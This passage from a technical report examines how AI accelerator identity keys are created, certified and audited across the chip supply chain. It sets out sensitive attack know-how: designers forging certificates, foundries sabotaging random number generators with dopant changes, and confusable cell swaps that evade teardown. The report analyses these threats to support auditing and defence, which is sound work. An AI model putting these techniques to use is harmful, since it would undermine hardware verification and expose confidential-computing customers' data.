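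It is also unclear whether the fuses hold the key itself or a value from which the chip computes it, and whether a class key or a PUF encrypts the fuse contents. The published accounts do not explain how the provisioner authority recognizes a genuine chip before signing.

Nvidia's clearest statement about copies of private identity keys is in its documentation for a different product, the GB200 switch tray. There, Nvidia writes that only the components that sign with these keys hold them. If the same is true of its GPUs, Nvidia keeps no copies of their keys. But the statement describes the finished tray, so it would still be true if a factory machine had generated the keys and then erased its copies.

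*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), refers to a "key fused onto the GPU" but gives no further detail about the key's origin. It presents attestation, the signed report on a GPU's identity and firmware, as a way to confirm that hardware vendors "did the right thing". This is reasonable for firmware, because a verifier can compare the reported hashes with published ones, but attestation can't confirm that a key was provisioned properly, because copying a key leaves no mark on the chip.

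The results of Nvidia's verification service don't give the provisioning site or the origin of the key either. The fields listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include the hardware model, an identifier for the GPU and whether debugging is enabled.

Large customers can at least check their own GPUs' public keys for duplicates, though finding none proves even less than it would for the vendor's full list.

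### Which processor can read the key

The sources disagree about which of the GPU's internal processors uses the identity key. Gu and colleagues conclude, mainly from Nvidia's patents, that only the SEC2 processor can read it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the FSP as the root of trust on Hopper and Blackwell, and leaves SEC2 out of the boot sequence. An Nvidia engineer attributes the signing to part of a third processor, the GSP, in the developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing*.

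Gu and colleagues think the difference between SEC2 and the FSP doesn't matter for security, since both are inside the trusted part of the chip. That is fair for a customer using a finished GPU, but the difference matters more to a factory auditor, because debug access to whichever processor reads the fuses could expose the key before the chip is locked. An earlier version of the study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), describes parts of its account as "well-reasoned speculations". The certificates are much stronger evidence, since the researchers extracted them from working hardware.

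### Blackwell and Rubin

Gu and colleagues tested only H100s. The white paper is evidence that Blackwell also has a fused key, but its use of the five-certificate chain is an inference. Nvidia may well have kept the chain, because existing verification software expects it.

Even less is public about Rubin. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing, so Rubin GPUs presumably have identity keys. Nvidia does not appear to have published how it provisions them.

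The available documents describe other parts of a Rubin system, such as the switch trays, whose certificates are discussed in the previous section. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the ConnectX-9 network chip. The top three certificates in the chip's chain come with the device's software image. The factory provisions the fourth and stores it in write-protected memory, and the chip generates the rest each time it starts. NVIDIA describes the same division for the older BlueField-3. These pages are more specific than anything on the GPUs about which certificate the factory creates, but they don't identify the provisioning site or the origin of the secret.

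### AMD's processors and accelerators

AMD publishes certificates for individual server CPUs. According to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, anyone can download them from AMD's key distribution service. Each one certifies the attestation key of a particular CPU running a particular set of firmware versions. It chains to AMD's root certificate through an intermediate certificate for the product family.

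This arrangement suggests that AMD keeps some data for each chip, possibly a copy of a secret, from which it derives the chip's public keys. When AMD releases new firmware, a CPU that left the factory years ago gets a new attestation key, and AMD's service has to supply a matching certificate, so AMD must be able to work out the new public key. AMD could have computed keys for many future versions in advance, but that seems less likely. Intel's root provisioning key serves a similar purpose. Nvidia doesn't need such data for its certificate chain because the GPU certifies its own attestation key.

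AMD does not appear to offer the same certificate service for its Instinct accelerators, which are a separate product line. AMD launched the Instinct MI400 series in July and advertises "advanced security" (AMD, 2026). A buyer can't tell from that phrase whether the accelerator has a device secret or who creates it.

### Caliptra's supporters and Caliptra in products

CHIPS Alliance (2025) names AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the founders of Caliptra. The Open Compute Project introduced it as a block that companies could build into future CPUs, GPUs and storage drives. Nvidia was already making the H100 when the project announced Caliptra in October 2022, and the published descriptions of Hopper and Blackwell name Nvidia's own FSP as the root of trust.

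ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* reports that cloud providers are increasingly building Caliptra into their chips and lists Intel among the project's members, but it names no product. Some accelerators may well contain Caliptra already, though a company's membership doesn't establish that any particular accelerator does.

A customer with access to the hardware can look for better evidence by comparing the accelerator's certificates with the fields CHIPS Alliance specifies for each certificate in a Caliptra chain. A match would support the vendor's claim, though another design could copy the format. Even a match would not show whether the chip generated its own seed.

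Google also uses OpenTitan, a separate security chip, but the fact that it has reached production isn't evidence about the keys in Google's own accelerators, the TPUs. CHIPS Alliance (2026) reports that Google and AMD engineers presented a way for data-centre operators to add their own identity certificates at an Open Compute Project meeting in October. These certificates would be independent of the vendor's "birth identities" and would not show how the accelerator got its first secret.

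### Several dies and one identity

An identity key is stored in one die, but an accelerator package contains many. Nvidia's H100 package holds one GPU die and 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and its Blackwell data-centre GPUs join two compute dies. According to AMD, each package in its Instinct MI350 series has eight compute dies stacked on two input/output dies. Neither Nvidia nor AMD appears to specify which die holds the key. An input/output die would be a natural place for AMD's key because those dies contain the shared system circuits, but this is a guess.

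The number of identity keys per package affects any count of accelerators based on those keys. A rack with 72 packages of two compute dies each would have 72 identities if there is one per package, and 144 if there is one per die. An inspector who doesn't know which applies could be wrong by a factor of two.

The timing of provisioning also affects what the certificate covers. If the factory writes the key and issues the certificate at wafer test, the certificate covers a single die. The packaging company could later mount that die beside compute dies that had failed their tests or came from an unreported production run, and the certificate would remain valid. If the factory waits until final test, it can link the key to the complete package and its measured performance. Once the dies are bonded together, it would be extremely difficult to move the die with the key to another package without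 destroying it.

A vendor can strengthen the link by recording every die's identifier at final test. Each time the accelerator starts, the die with the identity key could then read the other dies' identifiers and include them in its signed report. A buyer should ask whether the accelerator does this.

The GPU's certificate doesn't identify its memory stacks, which usually come from another company, but their condition can still affect the signed report. On some Hopper GPUs with faulty memory channels, diagnostics that are run before a possible return burn fuses to switch those channels off permanently. NVIDIA warned that this repair changes the hardware measurements in the report, so attestation can fail with some older drivers even though the GPU is genuine. Because the repair writes fuses after sale, an auditor should check that the fuses holding the identity key can no longer be written.

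### The security chip on the board

Some H100 boards carry a separate security chip, Microchip's CEC1736, which helps check the GPU's firmware at start-up. According to the Nvidia engineer in the forum thread, this chip attests to itself and to the flash memory that holds the firmware, while the GPU signs its own report. A relying party can't use the security chip's report to identify the GPU, because the signature would still be valid if someone unsoldered the chip or replaced the GPU beside it.

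The problem is larger in systems with many components. In the GB200 switch tray, separate security chips attest to the firmware of the management controller, the CPU, a programmable chip and the switches, and a TPM attests to the operating system's start-up software. The certificate for a switch identifies the security chip next to it, which does not establish that the switch itself is the one Nvidia installed.

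Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, gave a talk in June on attestation for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches. They listed several unsolved problems, including how to tie separate components together so that nobody can relay answers or substitute parts. As a partial remedy, the vendor could record which security chip it mounted beside which GPU, and the verifier could require fresh answers from both. This would expose a simple swap, but two genuine parts could still answer from different places.

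### Disclosure by vendor

In the table, "unknown" means the documents discussed above don't settle the point. "Not assessed" means the vendor's own documents for that accelerator have not yet been checked and may contain an answer.

| Vendor and accelerator | Source of the secret | Storage | Provisioning site | Certificate issuer | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia Hopper** | Unknown | Fuses | Unknown, during silicon manufacturing | Nvidia's provisioner authority | Nvidia's article and white paper; certificates that Gu and colleagues extracted from an H100 |
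| **Nvidia Blackwell** | Unknown | Fuses | Unknown | Presumably the same as Hopper | Nvidia's white paper |
| **Nvidia Rubin** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Presumably Nvidia | Documents on switch trays and network chips, not the GPU |
| **AMD Instinct** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | A certificate service for AMD's CPUs only; AMD co-founded Caliptra |
| **Google TPU** | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Google co-founded Caliptra, which doesn't show that a TPU contains it |
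| **Microsoft Maia** | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Microsoft co-founded Caliptra, which doesn't show that Maia contains it |
| **Intel Gaudi** | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Intel belongs to the Caliptra project; its published SGX scheme covers CPUs |
| **Amazon Trainium** | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
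| **Huawei Ascend** | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

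## What each company in the manufacturing chain could copy or forge

Nvidia doesn't publish where it provisions its GPUs, but it names many of the companies that build them. Their opportunities to copy or forge keys differ greatly. A test engineer might copy a secret as it is loaded into a chip, and a foundry could change the circuit that generates the secret. The chip's designer can forge an identity without doing either, because it can sign a certificate for any key it chooses.

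### The companies that build Nvidia's accelerators

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips on its 3 nm process, according to TrendForce. Nvidia also lists SPIL, which packages and tests chips, KYEC, which tests them, and Kinsus and UMTC, which make the substrates that packages are built on. Foxconn, Pegatron, Quanta, Wistron and Inventec build the systems, and the rack parts come from 25 factory sites in Taiwan. TSMC also makes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 on its 3 nm processes, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*.

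The list of sites keeps changing. Nvidia began making Blackwell wafers at TSMC's Arizona plant in October 2025, but I-Connect007's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Made in Arizona Still Head to Taiwan* (2025) reports that the company still relied on Taiwan to finish the chips. In July 2026, KYEC approved up to $1.4 billion for a US test plant (Wang, *KYEC approves US$1.4 billion US plant to expand chip testing capacity*, 2026). The plant will be in Texas and was on schedule in November (Wang, *Semiconductor testing company KYEC keeps US AI chip testing plant on track*, 2026). Packaging capacity is also so tight that foundries are passing overflow orders to OSATs, and DIGITIMES's *Marvell、NVIDIA訂單在握 封測大廠日月光、京元電迎結構性成長* (2026) names ASE and KYEC among the beneficiaries. Each new site that provisions chips needs an HSM or a connection to one, and employs people who could misuse it.

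The risks below belong to roles in this chain and are not accusations against any of the companies named.

### What each company could do on its own

The designer, such as Nvidia or AMD, chooses the class keys, signs the boot code and controls the HSMs. If it injects secrets, it can keep copies. Semiconductor Engineering, in an article promoting Rambus' provisioning service, presents it as an advantage that only the chipmaker knows the injected keys. If the chips generate their own secrets, the designer can learn them only through a flaw it built in.

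Most chip designers license some circuits, such as fuse memories, from suppliers, and a supplier could sell a noise source with less randomness than its data sheet states. Anyone can inspect Caliptra's digital logic, which CHIPS Alliance intends companies to use unmodified. But the specification does not cover analog blocks or circuits supplied by the foundry, which usually include the noise source and fuse cells. A buyer who reads the open code therefore still learns little about the parts that make the secret random and keep it hidden.

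The foundry receives the complete layout, including the class keys. A foundry engineer can therefore find a class key by searching a file, without the microscope a thief would need to find it in a finished chip. The foundry could also make extra wafers or alter the circuits.

Wafer-test staff handle identifiers, unlock tokens and failed dies. The packaging house handles the dies but usually doesn't run them, so its main opportunity is to package rejected or unreported extra dies. Semiconductor Engineering notes that grey-market chips often come from overproduction or reworked failures.

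If the vendor provisions keys at final test, that stage offers more opportunities for copying and forgery than any other. If the chip accepts a seed from the tester, the class-key weakness described earlier lets an operator make a clone by writing one seed into two chips. The vendor's registry then lists one accelerator instead of two, so someone could sell the second without a record. The HSM should raise an alarm when a known public key arrives with a new die identifier. But an operator might copy the identifier too, and then only a count of finished packages would reveal the extra chip.

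A board maker receives locked chips that already have certificates. It can't easily copy their keys, but it can build the chips into servers for an unapproved buyer. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of hardware for verifying how developers use AI chips, points out that accelerators are harder to divert from the supply chain when the security circuit is on the accelerator's own die. If the identity is in a separate security chip, someone can divert accelerators before the board maker adds that chip.

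The repair depot may have the token that reopens debug access. It also receives chips that their owners don't expect back, so it could report a working accelerator as scrapped and sell it. CHIPS Alliance warns that the owner's random value doesn't protect a chip if someone obtains its fuse data after the owner has programmed that value, for instance during a repair return. The owner should therefore stop trusting a chip's keys when it sends the chip away.

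The matrix assumes that each company acts alone, that a class key encrypts the fuse contents and that PUF enrolment happens entirely on the chip. Anyone with a finished chip can try the laboratory attacks described earlier, so the matrix lists them only for companies with a special opportunity to carry them out.

| Company | Injected secret | Secret generated on the chip | Secret from a PUF | Under every method |
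|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Designer** | Keep copies, or send one secret to two chips | Build in a weak generator or a hidden way to read the secret | Build in a hidden readout command, or PUFs that match | Certify any key; sell chips that it never lists |
| **Circuit-block supplier** | Leak the secret through the fuse block | Supply a weak generator | Supply a PUF with too little randomness | Nothing further |
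| **Foundry** | Weaken the key exchange that protects delivery, though it also needs a recording from the tester | Weaken the generator, then compute the secrets | Make the response predictable, then compute the secrets | Run extra wafers; tag false signing requests, though it also needs access to the HSM |
| **Wafer-test site** | If it provisions: copy or repeat secrets, unless the HSM encrypts them for each chip | If it provisions: misuse the generator's test settings, or write its own seed where the chip allows this | Enrol a chip twice and so ruin its identity | Leak unlock tokens; divert rejects |
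| **Packaging house** | Image the fuses of dies that already have a secret, though it also needs the class key | The same | Little, since a die without power gives no response | Package rejects and extra dies |
| **Final-test site** | If it provisions: copy or repeat secrets, unless the HSM encrypts them for each chip | If it provisions: misuse the generator's test settings, or write its own seed where the chip allows this | Enrol a chip twice and so ruin its identity | Swap or add signing requests if the checks are weak; report good chips as failures |
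| **Board maker** | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Divert finished accelerators |
| **Repair depot** | Extract the secret from returned chips in a laboratory | The same | The same, but only from a chip that still runs | Report working chips as scrapped |

On-chip generation and PUFs remove most of the test sites' opportunities to copy secrets, but they give the foundry a new one. If the chip generates its own secret, the foundry can sabotage the generator to make that secret guessable, and it can carry out the whole attack alone because it already knows the class key. A sabotaged generator in the chip doesn't make a secret drawn by an HSM guessable, which is a good reason to mix an injected secret with the on-chip one. The last column is the same for all three methods, so a vendor can't prevent false certificates or diverted chips by choosing a better source for the secret.

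### The designer can certify a key without a chip

The designer can forge an identity by generating a key pair on an ordinary computer, filling in a certificate with a plausible model and die identifier, and having its HSM sign the certificate. With Caliptra, the designer can compute the certificate's serial number from a published formula, which hashes the public key, shortens the hash to 20 bytes and adjusts two bits. A program that holds the private key can then sign the remaining certificates itself, using the hashes of genuine firmware, and the forged identity will pass every check that a remote customer can make.

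This forgery doesn't involve a real chip, so it works whether real chips get their secrets from an HSM, a generator or a PUF. The CSR tags, quotas and rules that require several people to approve a signature restrain the designer's employees but not the designer itself, which wrote the rules and can run another HSM under the same root key.

Forged identities can be used to steal data as well as to inflate a count. A customer of a confidential computing service sends data to a GPU only after checking its identity. If a program with a forged identity answers instead, the customer's keys and data go to whoever runs the program. An intelligence agency might value that data far more than a few accelerators.

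An owner with physical access to the chips can partly defend against forged identities. CHIPS Alliance recommends that the owner program a random value into each new chip on arrival, register the resulting second key, and then refuse any other second key that the chip's identity key endorses. A forged identity can't later join that fleet, because its keys aren't on the owner's list. But the owner must have the chip in hand and must register it over a connection that nobody can intercept. Someone who rents a GPU in another country can't do this and has to trust the owner's list.

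### Sabotaging a random number generator with dopants

A foundry can change what a transistor does without changing its shape by altering the dopants, the impurities that determine how each region of silicon conducts. Using the wrong dopant in a few places can hold a gate's output permanently at 0 or 1, while the wires and transistor outlines still match the design.

Becker (2013) applied this idea to the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator's last stage holds two 128-bit random values, *k* and *c*, and produces each output by encrypting *c* with AES under the key *k*. The sabotage fixes all of *k* and all but *n* bits of *c* at constants the attacker chooses, so only 2^*n* outputs are possible. Someone who knows the constants can list every possible output, while the numbers look random to everyone else.

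The sabotaged design passed the generator's built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests, according to a passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*. The self-test condenses its results into a short checksum, so an attacker can try different constants in a simulation until the checksum matches the expected value. The continuous health test also misses the sabotage, because it examines the noise source and the damage is several steps later. Becker and his colleagues altered a design, and there is no evidence that anyone sabotaged Intel's processors.

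A foundry could try something similar on an accelerator that generates its own secret. If the foundry left only 52 bits of randomness in the secret, the chance of any duplicate key among ten million chips would be about 1%, but the thousand GPUs from the earlier example could test every possible secret in 52 days. The raw noise samples, which the vendor needs for other reasons, would still look perfect.

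The vendor can catch this by testing the generator's final output in bulk. Half a billion outputs from one engineering chip should contain no repeats, but with only 52 bits of randomness they would contain about 28 repeated pairs. To escape this test, the saboteur would have to leave roughly 64 bits of randomness. A million GPUs would then need about seven months to try every possible value, which would be expensive even for a state. A more elaborate change that took effect only under rare conditions could still pass the test.

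### Comparing finished chips with their designs

Another approach is to take a chip apart and check that the foundry built what the designer ordered. Puschner and colleagues tried this in 2023 on four chips made on processes from 90 nm to 28 nm. They polished each chip down to its lowest layers, took thousands of electron-microscope images and used software to compare every standard cell, the basic building block of logic, with the design file. They couldn't alter finished chips, so one of them altered the design files instead, and the others searched for the mismatches without knowing where they were.

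Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that researchers found 37 of 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. The three changes they missed were all at 28 nm. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the images by comparing the positions of the small vertical contacts in each cell. The table covers the 24 changes that replaced one cell with another.

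| Process | Found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90 nm** | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| **65 nm** | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| **40 nm** | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| **28 nm** | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The perfect score is less reassuring because nobody had chosen the replacements to be hard to detect. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that have opposite functions but identical contact patterns, so they can't be distinguished even in perfect images of this type. One example is a buffer, which passes a signal on, and an inverter, which flips it. They found five such pairs at 28 nm and one each at 40 and 90 nm.

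A saboteur needs very few of these swaps. Replacing two cells in a 28 nm layout of Ibex, a small processor that OpenTitan also uses, made every program run with full privileges. The swaps required no new wiring, and one person with access to the files could make them between the designer's office and the mask shop. The researchers did not have the altered chips made. Testing the privilege checks would reveal this change but might miss a subtler one.

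Designers can avoid the nine cell types in the five confusable pairs, so that a saboteur cannot make an inconspicuous swap. At 28 nm this enlarged the Ibex design by 0.013% and slowed it by 0.047%, so an accelerator vendor has little reason not to do it, at least in the security block.

Dopant changes are harder to find. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer, and describes finding dopant changes in large modern designs as extremely difficult. Some electron-microscope methods make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect using them on a whole die to be expensive.

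None of these detection rates covers a process smaller than 28 nm, while current accelerators use processes in the 3 to 5 nm class. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike on smaller processes. X-rays may help. Physicists have imaged a sample of a 7 nm chip in three dimensions at 4 nm resolution. Collecting the data for one image took 40 hours, which could in theory fall to one hour, according to Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*. The method needs a particle accelerator as its light source. An inspector could at least limit the search to the circuits that handle the secret, since a block like Caliptra takes up only a tiny part of the die.

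*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, NIST, 2025) ranks the designer as a greater danger than the manufacturer, partly because a manufacturer has to add hardware, which makes its changes easier to find. On the paper's ten-point scale for inserted circuits, the threat falls from 10 to 8 if the manufacturer is honest and to 6 if the designer is. But a foundry can change dopants or swap cells without adding hardware, so the ranking probably understates what it could do to a key generator. For false certificates, the designer is clearly the greater danger.

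### Dividing trust between companies

OpenTitan's provisioning scheme depends on the foundry and the packaging company not working together. If the key that authenticates signing requests is a class key, the foundry can find it in the layout but has no connection to the HSM. If the foundry gives the class key to the packaging company, which otherwise lacks it, the packaging company can use it to tag a key made on a laptop and have that key certified through its tester's connection to the HSM.

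The assumption is weaker when one company does both jobs. TSMC packages many of the accelerators it makes, and foundries often test their own wafers. If the same company also provisions the chips, OpenTitan's condition depends on departments within that company not colluding, which is much harder for an outsider to judge. The assumption is also weaker when separate companies belong to the same group, as SPIL and ASE do.

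Another way to divide trust is to write secrets in two stages. *Multi-stage provisioning of secret data* (2022), a US patent application, describes these steps:

1. During wafer test, an HSM encrypts a key under a hardware key that all the chips share, and sends it to the die with a signed certificate. The die sends nothing back.
2. After someone has cut the wafer, a separate HSM, possibly in another facility, delivers a second key and certificate in the same way.
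3. The chip generates its own key pair and signs the public key with both delivered keys.
4. The second site's provisioning machine checks both signatures and both certificates before anyone releases the chip.

An employee who steals keys at one site can't complete the third step for a fake chip. A server also checks for duplicate certificates, so thieves at both sites would do best to use keys from a scrapped die, because that die will never report its own certificate.

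The scheme has two weak points. The same hardware key protects both deliveries, so someone who extracts it from one chip can decrypt recordings from both sites. The application also allows later checks to use only one of the two keys, on the grounds that both are safely inside the chip by then. A thief who had already copied that key could pass those checks without the other. A vendor that adopts the scheme should use a different hardware key for each stage and keep requiring both signatures.

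Random teardown looks for altered circuits rather than preventing theft. If the foundry changed the masks, every chip has the change, so one sample is enough if the inspector's method can detect it, and destroying more won't help if it can't. If the foundry altered only 1% of the chips, the inspector would need about 300 random samples for a 95% chance of including an altered one. At $30,000 each, those accelerators would cost $9 million before any laboratory work. The inspector should choose them from delivered goods so the factory can't pick which ones to hand over.

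| Defence | One dishonest employee at a test site | Foundry and final-test site together | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenTitan's authentication key** | The HSM rejects untagged requests | Fails if the key is a class key | Fails |
| **Keys written in two stages** | The thief gets only one of the two keys | Fails if the foundry also tests the wafers | Fails |
| **Random teardown** | Doesn't detect copied secrets or false certificates | May reveal altered circuits, but not false certificates | Fails, because a chip with a planted flaw matches its design |

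Restraining the designer would require someone outside the company to take part in issuing certificates. An independent body could add a second signature, which would work if that body saw each chip or checked the certificates against production records, but would add no protection if it signed whatever the designer sent.

### Insiders, governments and known cases

Dividing trust between sites protects best against theft by individuals. If each of two sites has a 2% chance of employing someone who steals keys in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of thefts at both that year is 0.04%. A government order removes that independence. TSMC's main plants, SPIL and KYEC are all in Taiwan, so one government could instruct all of them. Moving work to Arizona and Texas would shift that power to the US government, which could then have authority over the foundry, the test site and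 an American designer.

Motives differ too. A packaging or test employee can sell rejects or unlisted accelerators without any cryptographic skill. A foundry has much less to gain from sabotage, since its business depends on customers trusting it with their designs. A state that wants access to other people's data has the strongest reason to weaken a generator or obtain false certificates, and it can wait years for the result.

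Most of these attacks remain hypothetical. The nearest known cases are the spying on SIM-card makers, the Estonian cards with keys made outside the chip, and the alleged diversion of AI servers, all described earlier. There seems to be no public case of a cloned or forged accelerator identity. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2014) that nobody had yet reported a malicious circuit change in practice. This is weak evidence that none existed, because such changes are hard to find.

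CHIPS Alliance points out that vendors have their own interest in protecting the identity chain, because their repair returns and confidential computing services depend on it. That interest should make a vendor careful about thieves and dishonest suppliers, but it protects customers much less if a government orders the vendor to sign a false certificate and keep quiet.

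## Auditing the sites under GSMA SAS and Common Criteria

Accelerator buyers can't watch every test site that handles the chips' secrets. Buyers of SIM cards and smart cards have the same problem and rely on accreditation, in which outside auditors visit a site and issue a certificate that many customers accept. Two such schemes already cover some of the companies that make, package and test AI accelerators, but apparently for other products.

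### GSMA's Security Accreditation Scheme

GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, runs the Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS) so that each operator doesn't have to inspect its own suppliers. Its SAS-UP branch covers sites that make SIM chips and load keys into them, while its SAS-SM branch covers the servers that later send subscriptions to eSIMs over the network. SAS-UP is the closer model for accelerators. It has a category for sites that load a first set of keys while the chip is still with the semiconductor manufacturer, so that another company can add the rest later.

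Both branches of SAS share one set of requirements. GSMA's *FS.18 SAS Consolidated Security Requirements and Guidelines v9.1* (2023) divides them into eleven areas. It has 20 pages on computers and networks, 13 on keys and certificates, and eight on physical security. Newer editions have replaced it. GSMA's *SAS SM Certificate Valid* (2026), issued in August to a site of the SIM maker Valid, cites version 11.1 of the requirements and version 4.1 of the SAS-SM standard.

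A site has to divide its building into zones and control and record who passes between them. It has to screen staff before giving them access to sensitive areas, and arrange the work so that no one person can copy a key. The rules for keys apply from generation to destruction. The site also has to delete production data when it is no longer needed, destroy rejected chips, and account for every chip and data file so that the production line can't use the same file twice.

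According to GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme (SAS)* (2019), a SAS-UP certificate lasts one year at first and two years after each renewal. A site that has not started live production can get a provisional certificate if its systems and controls are complete. Security Explorations' *eSIM security*, a research lab's account of an attack discussed below, counted 74 accredited SAS-UP sites and 44 SAS-SM sites in July 2025.

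An eSIM maker can't get the certificate it needs to sign its chips' identities without SAS-UP accreditation, although GSMA describes the scheme as voluntary. GSMA staff confirmed this requirement in Security Explorations' *GSMA Inquiry Around eUICC / eSA Certification Scheme* (2025).

### Common Criteria site certificates

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating product security. A full evaluation covers a product's design, testing, resistance to attack and life cycle, meaning how the company develops, makes and delivers it. A site evaluation covers only the life-cycle part.

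Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2026), certified GlobalFoundries' wafer plant in Dresden against six life-cycle components. The two most relevant to key theft are:

- ALC_DVS.2, development security. The site must describe its physical, personnel and procedural protections and justify why they are sufficient.
- ALC_DEL.1, delivery. The site must have procedures that keep the product secure on its way to the next company.

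The other four cover version control, the items under that control, the production process as a whole, and the tools. The standard describes these in general terms, so European certification bodies wrote the *Minimum Site Security Requirements*, which specify concrete measures such as barriers, alarms, access rules and the handling of scrap. UTAC's *Private Site Security Target* (2025), for a plant in Singapore that adds solder bumps to security wafers, cites version 3.1.

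A chip vendor can reuse a site certificate in a product evaluation instead of paying for another visit. The product's evaluator still has to check that each site meets the assumptions in its neighbours' certificates, a step called splicing. For example, if the foundry's certificate assumes that the packaging house will count the wafers on arrival, the packaging house's procedures must include that count.

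Companies often advertise the result as "EAL6", a high evaluation assurance level. UTAC lists EAL6 but adds that only the site certification and life cycle classes apply. An "EAL6 fab" therefore has controls suitable for making an EAL6 product, but its certificate is no evidence that any chip made there would resist an attack.

The usual standard for security chips is a protection profile, BSI-CC-PP-0084, which sets common requirements for chips of this type. According to GSMA's *eSIM Compliance Report 2025* (2025), 97 of the 116 consumer eSIM chips declared since 2017 relied on it for their hardware security. It divides a chip's life into seven phases, which correspond roughly to the following steps for an accelerator:

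| Phase in PP-0084 | Closest step for an accelerator |
|---|---|
| **1. Software development** | Writing the firmware |
| **2. Chip development** | Designing the circuit and choosing class keys |
| **3. Manufacturing**, including masks, wafer test and any first loading of data | The same, with identifiers and unlock tokens written at wafer test |
| **4. Packaging** | Packaging and final test, where many vendors would write the device secret |
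| **5. Integration into a product** | Board and server assembly |
| **6. Personalization** | Adding the owner's random value |
| **7. Use** | Running in a data centre |

The chip maker's part of the evaluation ends at delivery, which the profile allows after phase 3 or phase 4. An accelerator vendor that provisions at final test would have to choose phase 4, because an evaluation that ended after phase 3 would stop just before the factory writes the secret.

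The EU's scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and replaces the national schemes for certifying products. The minimum site requirements became one of its supporting documents. The Dresden plant's two latest certificates suggest that little changed for sites. The earlier one, BSI (2024), used version 3.1 of Common Criteria. The 2026 certificate, valid until June 2028, uses the 2022 edition and adds EUCC procedures, but the six components are the same. The change is bigger for product vendors, who must now deal with vulnerabilities found after certification.

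### One audit from application to certificate

Suppose a wafer-test site wants to inject identity keys and applies under SAS. The published guidance is most detailed for SAS-SM, but the sequence is similar:

1. The site describes its activities and names any supporting sites, such as the office where the chip vendor's HSM generates the keys.
2. Before live production starts, two auditors carry out a "dry" audit, checking the systems and controls without real customer data. If the site passes, GSMA issues a provisional certificate for nine months.
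3. Within those nine months, auditors return for a "wet" audit of the live line, normally over two days.
4. The auditors update their report, the site corrects any serious faults, and GSMA issues the full certificate.

GSMA's *FS.09 SAS SM Methodology v9.0* (2023) says auditors review documents, conduct interviews and run tests in specific areas. The site pays for the audit, and GSMA's *SAS SM Costs Guidance v9* (2023) sets the fee for a wet audit at €12,600 for members and €14,100 for non-members, plus travel expenses.

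SPIL, one of the packaging and test companies that Nvidia lists as suppliers, went through these stages in Taichung. GSMA's *SAS UP Provisional Certificate Siliconware Precision Industries Co. Ltd. Taichung Taiwan 1223* (2023) was valid until December 2023. A full certificate followed, valid until October 2024 and then renewed until October 2026.

Under Common Criteria, the site first writes a security target, which describes its activities, the threats it faces and its protections. A licensed laboratory evaluates this document and visits the site. A certification body such as BSI then reviews the laboratory's report.

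Under either scheme, an auditor at a site that injects keys should ask to see records that the site can't easily prepare for the visit:

| Question | Evidence to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Can one person get at the keys?** | The record of the last key loading, compared with the HSM log and the door log for that hour | A person who signed the record never entered the room |
| **Does secret data stay behind?** | Deletion logs, and a search of one tester's disk and backups | Files from finished orders |
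| **Could two dies receive the same secret?** | The full history of one wafer, including interrupted and retested dies | The same file appears in two sessions |
| **Where are the rejects?** | Wafer maps, the contents of the scrap store and destruction records with two signatures | The counts differ |
| **Who can change the test program?** | The list of approved versions, compared with the program on a tester chosen by the auditor | An unlisted version |
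| **Do former staff still have access?** | The personnel list, compared with active badges and accounts | A leaver's badge still works |

### What a certificate leaves out

SPIL's renewal certificate, *SAS UP Certificate Siliconware Precision Industries Co. Ltd. Taichung Taiwan 1026* (GSMA, 2024), shows why a buyer should read a certificate's scope as well as the name on it. SPIL writes data for a single customer, which encrypts the data at its own site and supplies the test program and the computers that receive the data. SPIL can't decrypt the data and treats the process as a "black-box", so the auditors did not examine key handling at SPIL. The certificate names Qualcomm's San Diego office as the supporting site that generates the data, and its validity depends on that office's own certificate.

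This is a sound arrangement, much like OpenTitan's encrypted injection. But SPIL's SAS-UP auditors checked the building, the staff and the production controls, so a customer also has to read the Qualcomm certificate to learn about the keys. A customer who knows only that SPIL holds SAS-UP might wrongly assume that the auditors had checked how it protects keys.

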